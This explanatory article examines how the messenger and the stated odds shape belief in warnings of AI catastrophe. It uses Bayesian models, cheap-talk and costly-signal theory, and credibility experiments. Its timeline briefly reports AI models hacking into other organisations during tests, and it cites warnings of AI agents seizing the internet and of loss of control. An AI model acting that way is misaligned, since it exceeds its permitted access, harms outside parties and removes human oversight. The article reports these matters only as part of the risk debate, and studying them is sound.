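# Warning of Uncertain Catastrophe: How the Messenger and the Stated Odds Shape What People Believe

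## What is claimed when someone warns of a catastrophe

Risk communication is the study of how people describe dangers and how listeners interpret those descriptions. Much of the research concerns hazards with a long record, such as storms or the side effects of drugs. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. Warnings about it are harder to judge because listeners can seldom check them against experience and have to rely on the wording and on the messenger, the person or organisation making the claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become the most public case. Some people who build AI systems say the technology could end human life, and critics answer that this is only a story, or that telling it helps AI companies.

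The plainest form of the warning is "AI may kill everyone". It describes an event, though less exactly than it seems to, and gives no time limit or probability. In the news report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) wrote that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. That version adds a time limit but still gives no probability.

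Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The title is about extinction, but Christiano's words are about loss of control, which people might survive even if they could no longer switch the machines off. The probability of losing control is therefore at least as high as the probability of dying out because of it, and a figure for one should not be read as a figure for the other. Some speakers also have a different cause in mind. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, divided doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving AI comes to control people and those where a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon, so a figure for "AI catastrophe" may cover both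 or only one.

Small changes to a warning's time limit can make a large difference to the yearly risk it implies. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, but the summary at the head of the article gives the period as "this decade". Counted from September 2026, the next decade runs to 2036, while this decade ends in 2030 at the latest. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 1% a year, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would come to about 2.4% a year.

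A warning may also be conditional. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet, unless companies spent longer on safeguards, as Veiga reported. Leaving out the "unless" would change the claim considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker puts the chance of disaster at 20% if companies carry on as they are and at 2% if governments slow them down, and thinks the two futures equally likely. The overall probability is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The speaker could honestly quote 20%, 2% or 11%, and a listener who hears only the number can't tell what it assumes about government action.

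A warning that a catastrophe "may" happen doesn't give its probability, since "may" is as correct at one in a million as at nine in ten. It doesn't give any evidence either. Experts disagree widely about both the probability and the evidence. Veiga found no consensus on how likely the scenarios are and no widely accepted estimate of how soon they could happen. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. The report described early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

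### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The best-known AI warning deliberately leaves almost all of this open. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign.

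The sentence has no probability, no date and no account of how the extinction would happen. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that he kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. This worked, as many leading figures who had not signed a longer open letter two months earlier signed this one (Fortune, 2023). Altman was among them, although he had criticized the earlier letter for lacking technical nuance. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that the worried experts would know about one another and everyone else would know about them too.

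The statement is so brief that it leaves unclear how likely its signers think extinction is. A scientist who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both sign honestly, because a risk's priority depends on the size of the harm and what people can do about it as well as the odds. The list of names is good evidence that many informed people think the risk deserves attention, but hardly any evidence of how large they think it is.

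### Counted frequency and credence

Weather forecasters can give a probability of rain every day because rain is common. The US National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* defines a 30% chance of rain as a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at a particular point over a certain period. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) explains that, in practice, some rain follows on 3 out of 10 occasions when conditions are like today's. Anyone with the records can check this by counting the days. A probability of this kind is a frequency within a group of cases, called the reference class.

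Listeners misunderstand even a forecast of rain. Gigerenzer and his colleagues stopped 750 people in public places in five cities and asked whether a "30%" chance of rain tomorrow meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region. About two thirds of the New Yorkers correctly chose days. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was 30% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the confusion to forecasts that do not state the reference class (what the percentage is a percentage of), so listeners supply their own. They also describe a psychiatrist who told patients on the antidepressant Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

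The choice of class also changes the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct and denies that this is a real problem, but even on that view someone has to construct the probability.

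The trouble is much worse for human extinction, because it has never happened and there are no cases to count. People compare it with other events instead. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, feared disasters that mostly failed to arrive because people adjusted in time. A pessimist could just as well choose species that met a more capable competitor. The record is also biased, because observers only ever find themselves in places that escaped destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival therefore can't show that Earth-destroying events are rare. They used data on the ages of planets to avoid this bias and derived an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years. But their limit covers only exogenous catastrophes, those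 that come from outside, so it doesn't apply to a technology that people are building now.

That leaves credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. Someone's credence in an event is *p* if they would exchange a prize *S*, payable if the event occurs, for the certain sum *pS*. For someone with a credence of 10%, £10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event occurs. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet on extinction, so the usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet. In the AI debate, p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though the exact event and time limit vary by speaker.

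Consistency puts some limits on a person's credences. Extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2036, so a consistent person cannot think extinction by 2036 less probable than extinction by 2030. But consistency does not help settle a dispute between someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50%.

Some theorists would reject such figures altogether. Richard von Mises, a founder of the frequency theory, held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, and by that standard p(doom) is meaningless too. His critics reply that the standard rules out far too much, because he defined probability only for infinite sequences and no real group of people is infinite. By contrast, *Objective Probability* (2013) sets out a way to give even a unique event a frequency, by putting it in the smallest reference class for which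 statistics exist. This is sensible for tomorrow's rain, but for extinction by AI the smallest such class might be as wide as "disasters that people have feared", and few people on either side would put much trust in a frequency drawn from it. So a figure for an unprecedented catastrophe can only be a credence. A credence can still be well or badly founded, and a listener can fairly ask how far the evidence supports it.

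### Overclaiming and underclaiming

A speaker can mislead people about how probable a catastrophe is and, separately, about how much evidence supports that probability. For example, a forecaster who has seen rain on 3 of 10 similar days and another who has seen it on 300 of 1,000 will both say the chance of rain is 30%. After one more rainy day, the first forecaster's figure rises to 36%, while the second's barely changes.

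Overclaiming means stating or implying a higher probability, or firmer evidence for it, than the speaker has, and underclaiming means stating or implying a lower probability or weaker evidence. A researcher might put the probability of extinction from AI at 10%, based on theoretical arguments and some troubling laboratory tests. If she announces that "science has proved there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI will kill us", she underclaims the probability and overclaims the evidence. If she says "call it a hunch, but we are all going to die", she does the reverse. Calling the first statement cautious or the second alarmist describes how each misstates the probability but leaves out how it misstates the evidence.

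In both cases, whether a speaker has overclaimed depends on the speaker's own beliefs and arguments, not on the truth about AI. Someone who believes in a 90% chance of doom on thin arguments, and says exactly that, may be badly mistaken but has not overclaimed.

The press release for the 2023 statement drifted on both scales. Its headline described a "risk of extinction from AI on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories had compared the priority of the risks, not their size. The Center for AI Safety also described the coalition of experts as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, although signatures cannot establish that.

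AI companies face both charges. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying the power of what they are building. The Los Angeles Times reported that some cynics think the biggest companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors.

### Messengers and audiences

Which of these charges a listener believes depends largely on the messenger's credibility, meaning how far the listener thinks the messenger knows the truth (expertise) and will report it (trustworthiness). A listener may see one quality in a messenger without the other. The Center for AI Safety sorted its signatories by expertise, into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Amodei among the scientists. A listener may accept that label and still doubt that the head of a company that sells AI will speak candidly about it. By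 contrast, Laurence Tribe, a Harvard legal scholar on the same list, has no AI product to sell but also no special knowledge of how AI systems work.

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 illustrates the difference between expertise and perceived candour. He wrote that he left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Leaving did not change what he knew about neural networks, but it gave listeners one less reason to suspect he was holding back. Even an expert's skill at building AI systems does not obviously carry over to forecasting what societies will do with them.

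Audiences also differ in what they have to do with a warning. A voter who hears "AI may kill everyone" only has to form an attitude, which can stay vague. An official has to choose a measure, find the legal power for it and justify it to the people it burdens, some of whom will ask what happens if the danger never comes.

The more burdensome a precaution is, the more probable the loss must be to justify it. A precaution with burden *c* that fully prevents a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *c*/*L*. The people Gigerenzer and colleagues questioned would take an umbrella, on average, at a little over a 50% chance of rain, which is reasonable if carrying it is about half as bad as getting wet. The threshold is far lower for human extinction, but to defend a burdensome measure an official still needs some idea of the probability and of how much the measure would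 reduce it. Less burdensome measures need less support of this kind. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that sets up a framework for independent bodies to assess AI systems, and a legislator could defend that law without any figure for extinction. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, is harder to defend without one. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban, relies on the concern of leading scientists and cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

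### Public warnings about AI, 1951 to 2026

- **1951:** The mathematician Alan Turing predicts that AI will eventually take control from humans. Another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, gives a similar warning less than ten years later.
- **March 2023:** More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders sign an open letter that asks AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
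- **1 May 2023:** Hinton announces that he has left Google.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models hacked into other organisations during tests. Employees of both companies and of Google DeepMind sign a letter that urges the US government to coordinate a global slowdown.
- **August 2026:** Sanders asks the heads of AI companies to pause development.
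- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns. Days later Amodei calls on the industry to slow down, and President Trump plays down the need for his administration to check AI development.
- **Later in 2026:** Philip Ball, in an essay for the British magazine Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction threat a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns that people may lose control of self-improving AI.

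## How a listener weighs a warning against the speaker's motives

A listener who thinks a company profits from alarm has a reason to discount its warnings, but still has to decide by how much. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer once the listener has estimated how the speaker behaves. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then:

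odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The speaker's motives affect the listener's odds only through this ratio. If the speaker would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1, and multiplying the listener's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged.

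### The same warning from different speakers

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, then hears a warning that it is. An independent tester would warn with probability 0.8 if the system were dangerous and 0.1 if it were safe, so the tester's warning is 8 times as likely if the system is dangerous. This raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%. A firm that gains from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the system were dangerous and 0.6 if it were safe. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the firm's warning raises the listener's estimate to 14%. A campaign group that nearly always warns, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, raises it to about 10.5%.

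The firm is actually a little better than the tester at catching danger, since it warns about 90% of dangerous systems and the tester about 80%. Its warnings are weak evidence because it also warns about 60% of the safe ones. The same rule applies to silence, which can tell a listener something too:

| Speaker | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio | Listener after a warning | Listener after silence |
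|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Firm that gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Group that nearly always warns | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Firm that loses by alarm | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% | 6.6% |

These figures limit the force of the hype objection, the argument that a company's warnings about its own product are evidence of salesmanship and not of danger. If the objection is entirely right, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 10%. The listener's estimate would fall below 10% only if the firm warned more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones. A firm could do this by promoting harmless products as frightening and keeping quiet about real faults, but a profit motive alone doesn't establish that it does.

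People sometimes take a distrusted speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another and so convinces the customer that the other is better. In their first experiment, 99 people rated claims on six topics from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 1.8 points on average, and unreliable speakers lowered them by about 0.7. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 other people, unreliable speakers lowered the ratings by about 1.7 points.

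Taken literally, this makes the strong assumption that the drug addict tends to recommend the wrong medicine. People may instead have reasoned, more sensibly, that if the claim were true, someone better placed would have made it. An audience that hears a warning only from the company selling the product might likewise doubt it because no one else has given it.

### When the motive is itself in doubt

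The last row of the table describes a firm that loses by raising an alarm, perhaps because its customers would leave. It would warn about only about 40% of dangerous systems, but it would also warn about only 5% of safe ones, so its ratio is 0.4/0.05 = 8, as high as the independent tester's. This high ratio is why audiences should give more credence to speakers who argue against their own interest, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

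The listener usually doesn't know which row applies to an AI company. A warning might scare off customers and bring on regulation. It might also make the product sound powerful, or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose the listener gives each kind of firm a 50% chance, and imagine 2,000 such cases, of which 200 involve a dangerous system.

| | Warnings about dangerous systems | Warnings about safe systems | All warnings |
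|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms that gain from alarm | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 630 |
| 1,000 firms that lose by alarm | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 85 |
| All firms | 130 | 585 | 715 |

Of the 715 warnings, 130 concern a dangerous system, so the listener's probability of danger rises from 10% to 18%. But 630 come from firms that gain from alarm, so the probability that this firm gains from alarm rises from 50% to 88%. The warning therefore strengthens the listener's belief that the firm is hyping its product much more than the belief that the product is dangerous.

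This happens even if the firm is sincere and stands to lose by speaking. A doubtful listener thinks that real dangers are rare and that a reluctant firm would seldom have reason to warn, so they expect most warnings to come from the other kind of firm. A listener who starts at 90% also comes to suspect the firm, but their suspicion rises only to 70%, because they think a reluctant firm has plenty to warn about. A sincere firm therefore loses the most trust with the audience it most needs to persuade. That loss also weakens its later warnings. If the same firm warns about a second, unrelated system, the doubtful listener will move from 10% to only 15%, whereas the first warning moved them to 18%.

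*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives an everyday example. Someone who gets a text from a relative asking for money worries about the relative, but if the same text comes from an acquaintance, they may first suspect a scam. The textbook form of Bayes' rule assumes that the listener completely trusts the description they have of how the source behaves. People tend to drop that assumption when they would hardly ever expect that message from the source.

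### Surprising claims and trust in the source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a listener who judges a claim and its source at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. Here *h* is the listener's probability that the danger is real, *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* is the probability that a randomiser gives a warning.

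If the danger is real, a warning comes from a reliable source or from a randomiser who happens to warn, with total probability *r* + *a*(1 − *r*). If the danger is not real, only a randomiser would warn, with probability *a*(1 − *r*). The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A warning also multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by *h*/*a*, because a reliable source warns exactly when the danger is real, which the listener expects with probability *h*, while a randomiser warns with probability *a*.

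If *h* is 10% and *r* and *a* are both 50%, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the probability of danger rises from 10% to 25%. Meanwhile, the odds that the source is reliable fall from even to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. The listener therefore believes the claim more but trusts the speaker less, as Bayes' rule requires whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, meaning that the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable speaker is to make it.

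A speaker can make a very improbable claim without losing any trust. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) gives the example of a fair lottery, where nobody doubts a witness who reports the winning number, although that number had a tiny chance of winning. In the terms above, *a* is also tiny, because a witness who was making up a number would be very unlikely to pick that one. The claim "This technology could kill everyone" is different, because many listeners find it improbable but an unreliable speaker could easily make it.

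Experiments roughly support this pattern. When Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate speakers' reliability before and after hearing their claims, ratings rose by about half a point out of 10 after an expected claim and fell by about 1.1 after an unexpected one. A repeat with 79 people confirmed the rise, but the fall was only 0.2 points and statistically inconclusive.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, used a case closer to a catastrophe warning. They told 100 people that the UK stock market had historically had a 5% chance of crashing within any six months, but the participants' own estimates averaged 32%. They then quoted an economist who was completely certain of a crash in the next six months. Participants came to think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. A second group of 100 responded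 the same way.

### Why independent warnings count for more

The economist's reputation recovered once two more economists predicted the crash, even though the first had added nothing to the original prediction. Trust falls and recovers in the same way in the Bovens–Hartmann model. With the numbers used above, the listener's trust in the first source falls from 50% to 17% after its warning, then rises to 33% when a second independent source agrees and to 50% when a third does. The probability of danger rises from 10% to 25% after the first warning, 50% after the second, and 75% after the third. As McGrew puts it, agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility one of them lost.

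*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats a source as independent if what it reports is unaffected by what other sources report, though an independent source may still be wrong. For independent sources, the listener multiplies the ratios. Two independent testers with a ratio of 8 each have a joint ratio of 64, which takes the listener from 10% to 88%. If the second tester only repeats the first, the second warning was certain to follow whether or not the system is dangerous, so its ratio is 1 and the listener stays at the 47% reached after the first warning.

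Most real cases lie between pure copying and full independence, and even a moderate suspicion of copying makes the second warning much less persuasive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second tester is echoing the first, and that the work is otherwise independent. The probability that both testers warn is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 if the system is dangerous and 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055 if it is safe. The ratio of these probabilities is about 13, which raises the listener's probability of danger to 59%, much nearer to the 47% from one tester than to the 88% from two independent ones.

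Sources can also depend on each other without copying, for instance if they learned the same mistaken method. After participants had heard from the third economist, Madsen and colleagues told them that all three had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, most of all when the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. When biologists instead predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already thought likely, a shared school mattered only if it had a bad reputation.

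A long list of signatures under a warning is hard to weigh because the signers may not have reached their views independently. More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, but many of them worked in the same few laboratories and had read the same arguments. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's word and much weaker evidence than 350 independent findings. Its exact weight depends on how many reached their view separately, which the list doesn't show. Climate science has a similar difficulty. In *Public reception of climate science*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2016) include the perceived level of scientific consensus and the perceived reliability of scientists among the factors that can limit people's trust in those who communicate the science. Someone who suspects that climate scientists all copy one another can accept that there is a consensus and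 still give it little weight.

Agreement on something odd is especially strong evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book on Bayesian reasoning, examines what it calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses to an implausible event can be more convincing than witnesses to a plausible one. For example, if two testers who have never met both report that a system copied itself to the same obscure server, chance is a poor explanation of the match. Chance or fashion would be an adequate explanation if both reported only that the system "could be dangerous".

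More sources are not always better, though. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found exceptions to the idea that varied evidence is stronger. Suppose the listener gives each source a 10% chance of being reliable and thinks an unreliable source reports danger at random 10% of the time. One report from each of two sources then has a joint likelihood ratio of about 4.5, but two reports from a single source have a ratio of about 12, because a source reporting at random would seldom report danger twice in a row. A company can't strengthen its warning this way by repeating it, because the exception requires an unreliable source's reports to be independent of each other, and a firm with a commercial reason to warn once has the same reason to warn again.

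### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the two sides want different things. In their model, a better-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies.

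An invented example shows why. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match how dangerous a system is, and thinks every level of danger equally likely. A firm knows the true level and always wants rules 10 points stricter than that, because strict rules would burden its rivals. If the regulator believed exact figures, the firm would report 60 when the true level was 50. If the regulator then subtracted 10 to correct for this, the firm would report 70. So no exact figure is believable. But the firm can truthfully report whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator will then set the strictness at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the firm wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it prefers the "low" answer when the danger is below 30 and the "high" answer when it is above.

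In this example, the "high" range runs from 30 to 100 and the "low" range only from 0 to 30, so a speaker who leans towards alarm is vaguest about the most serious dangers, where the regulator most needs detail. The firm could credibly use up to five grades if it wanted rules only 2 points stricter, but it could convey nothing if it wanted them 25 or more points stricter. Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, the signal is more informative in this sense when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

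Not all talk is cheap in this way. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which the listener can verify what the speaker discloses, so the speaker may withhold information but can't lie. Kartik (2003) points out in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that people usually communicate through several channels at once, and that misreporting hurts the speaker in some of them. An AI company can talk about danger in an interview without penalty, but if it also hands over its test records, it could be sued if they are false.

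### Costly signals

A sincere speaker can also back a warning with a costly signal, which is a statement or act that someone who did not mean it would lose too much by making. The loss must be much greater for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one, so spending a lot of money is not enough. A firm that gains from alarm would willingly spend a million dollars on advertising how powerful its system is, because the campaign sells the system.

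Suppose the firm that gains from alarm stops selling the system when it warns, and that it would do this with probability 0.3 if the system is dangerous and 0.03 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the listener's belief that the system is dangerous rises from 10% to 53%, compared with 14% after the bare warning. The firm is less likely to give this costly warning than the bare one even if the system is dangerous, but the probability falls by a larger factor if the system is safe.

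In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorted such costs by when the speaker incurs them and whether they depend on the speaker's later conduct. He was studying threats between states. The examples in the last column are invented and involve an AI firm that says its system is too dangerous to release.

| Type of cost | When the speaker pays | Depends on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
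| Sunk | Beforehand | No | The firm has destroyed a finished product |
| Reducible | Beforehand | Yes, following through offsets it | The firm pays a deposit and recovers it if it holds the system back |
| Installment | Later | No | The firm is bound to pay outside inspectors for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a speaker who backs down pays | The firm owes a penalty if it releases the system |

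Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. The threat's cost to Country X was set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 10, and participants judged how likely Country X was to carry it out. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible whatever its type, but a cost of 2 did so only when it was reducible. If warnings work the same way, a small sacrifice will mostly fail to make a warning more credible unless the speaker gets it back by keeping their word.

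A threat is about what the speaker will do, so a country that accepts heavy losses to make one gives good evidence of its intentions, which is all its opponent needs to know. A warning is about the world. A firm that accepts heavy losses to issue one gives good evidence that it believes the warning, but it could be ruining itself over a danger that doesn't exist. The losses count against the suspicion that the warning is hype, but they don't show that the firm has the expertise to judge the danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that governments take an interest in costly signals about AI, partly because the companies leading the work may have different motives from the states they are based in.

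### Whether people reason this way

One objection is that few listeners could say whether a company would warn about 60% of safe systems or 30%, and most will never try. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* argues that filtering out information that isn't credible is probably hard mental work, and predicts that such information will therefore affect people's beliefs even when they know the source is untrustworthy. If so, a warning may still slightly affect the beliefs of a listener who has consciously dismissed it as hype.

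The experiments on ordinary people support the direction of the model's predicted effects better than their size. Participants trusted speakers less when their claims were surprising, more when others agreed, and less again when the speakers who agreed shared a background. An earlier experiment by Hahn, Harris and Corner, which Collins and colleagues summarise, found that people weighed the speaker and the content of an argument together, as they should under Bayes' rule, even in made-up stories that gave them little reason to care. But participants also turned against unreliable speakers when, under the Bovens–Hartmann model, they should have disregarded them.

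More troublingly, the method may not work well even for someone who computes perfectly. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and revised their trust after each, according to how well the report fitted what they already believed. When these listeners started with no leaning about the claim itself, they ended up about as accurate as listeners who kept their initial level of trust fixed. None of them could recognise a consistent liar, because they began by mildly trusting the source and took its consistent lies for confirmation. The researchers concluded that neither revising trust nor keeping it fixed solves the problem unless the listener has a record of the source's past successes and failures.

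There is no such record for a catastrophe. Pilditch, Madsen and Custers (2019), in *False prophets and Cassandra's curse*, name only one other main way to judge a report, which is to test it first-hand, and nobody can do that with an extinction. The likelihood ratio for a warning of extinction therefore remains a matter of judgement, and listeners can easily choose a ratio that suits what they already think.

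The model is still useful for locating a disagreement. Two people may both accept the tester's ratio of 8, but if one starts at 10% and the other at 1%, they end at 47% and 7.5%. Arguing about the tester's motives won't settle this, because they differ only in their starting points. If they instead share a starting point and differ over the ratio, they can look for evidence, such as how often this speaker has kept quiet about a system that turned out to be harmless. A company's warnings about extinction have no track record, but a listener can look up whether its smaller predictions came true.

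## Experiments and polls on who is believed

Most people who hear a warning judge it by the name attached to it, and few look up the messenger's record. Psychologists can measure how much the name matters by giving different people the same text under different names.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale four short articles each on disputed questions of the day, two under a trusted name and two under a distrusted one. One article said that the United States could (or, in another version, could not) already build an atomic submarine. Some students were told it was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had called trustworthy, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had called trustworthy.

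The main results come from the 61 students who attended every session, which gives 244 readings. Under a trusted name, opinions shifted towards the article's conclusion in 23.0% of readings, after subtracting those that shifted away. Under a distrusted name the figure was 6.6%. The name affected whether students accepted the conclusion but made little difference to how well they learned the facts. They answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly under a trusted name and 81.5% under a distrusted one. The gap in opinion change was widest for the submarine (36% against zero), but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist had slightly more effect than Fortune magazine. Each of these topic figures rests on only about 30 readings, so the results for any single topic are weak evidence.

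When the students answered the same questions again four weeks later, the source's name no longer affected their answers, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the study. Most of them could still name the source when asked, so it is more likely that the argument had begun to come to mind without its source than that they had forgotten the source sooner than the argument. In experiments over the next two decades, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed mainly because trusted sources lost influence, while distrusted ones gained little. Someone who dismisses an AI company's warning as hype may therefore never come to believe it merely by forgetting where it came from.

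### Speaking against one's own interest

A distrusted speaker can be much more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave readers an argument about the powers of the law, made by either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he wanted those powers reduced, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he wanted them increased.

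In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined why this happens. They distinguished two suspicions a listener may have. One is that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided picture of the facts, which they called knowledge bias. The other is that he knows the facts but shades them to please his audience, which they called reporting bias. Participants read a politician's speech against a company accused of polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive if the politician had business ties or was addressing a pro-business audience than if his background or audience favoured environmental causes. Readers had expected him to side with the company in the first two cases, so they concluded that the facts must have compelled him to speak against it.

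People who warn of an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss the idea both face suspicions of knowledge bias and reporting bias. A safety researcher who has spent ten years among worried colleagues may sincerely believe a one-sided case, and so may an engineer who has spent ten years among enthusiasts. An executive may knowingly overstate or understate the risk to protect the value of their shares. Giving up the shares addresses the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias.

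The experiments on self-interest are of limited help in understanding warnings from AI companies, because everyone could see what the criminal stood to gain, whereas an AI company's motive for warning is in doubt. The effect also depends on surprise. If listeners come to expect warnings from a company, another one won't surprise them, even if it still costs the company money.

### Doctors and industry-funded trials

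Experts also discount a source with a financial motive, even when they can inspect the work. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of clinical trials of invented drugs, such as "lampytinib", to 503 specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom took part. The researchers randomly varied the funding disclosure and the rigor of each trial, using features such as sample size, length of follow-up and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting.

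The doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But disclosing that a drug company had paid for a trial made them think less of its methods, believe its findings less and be less willing to act on them, regardless of the trial's quality. The New England Journal of Medicine reported that, of the three kinds of disclosure, funding from the US government's National Institutes of Health inspired the most confidence.

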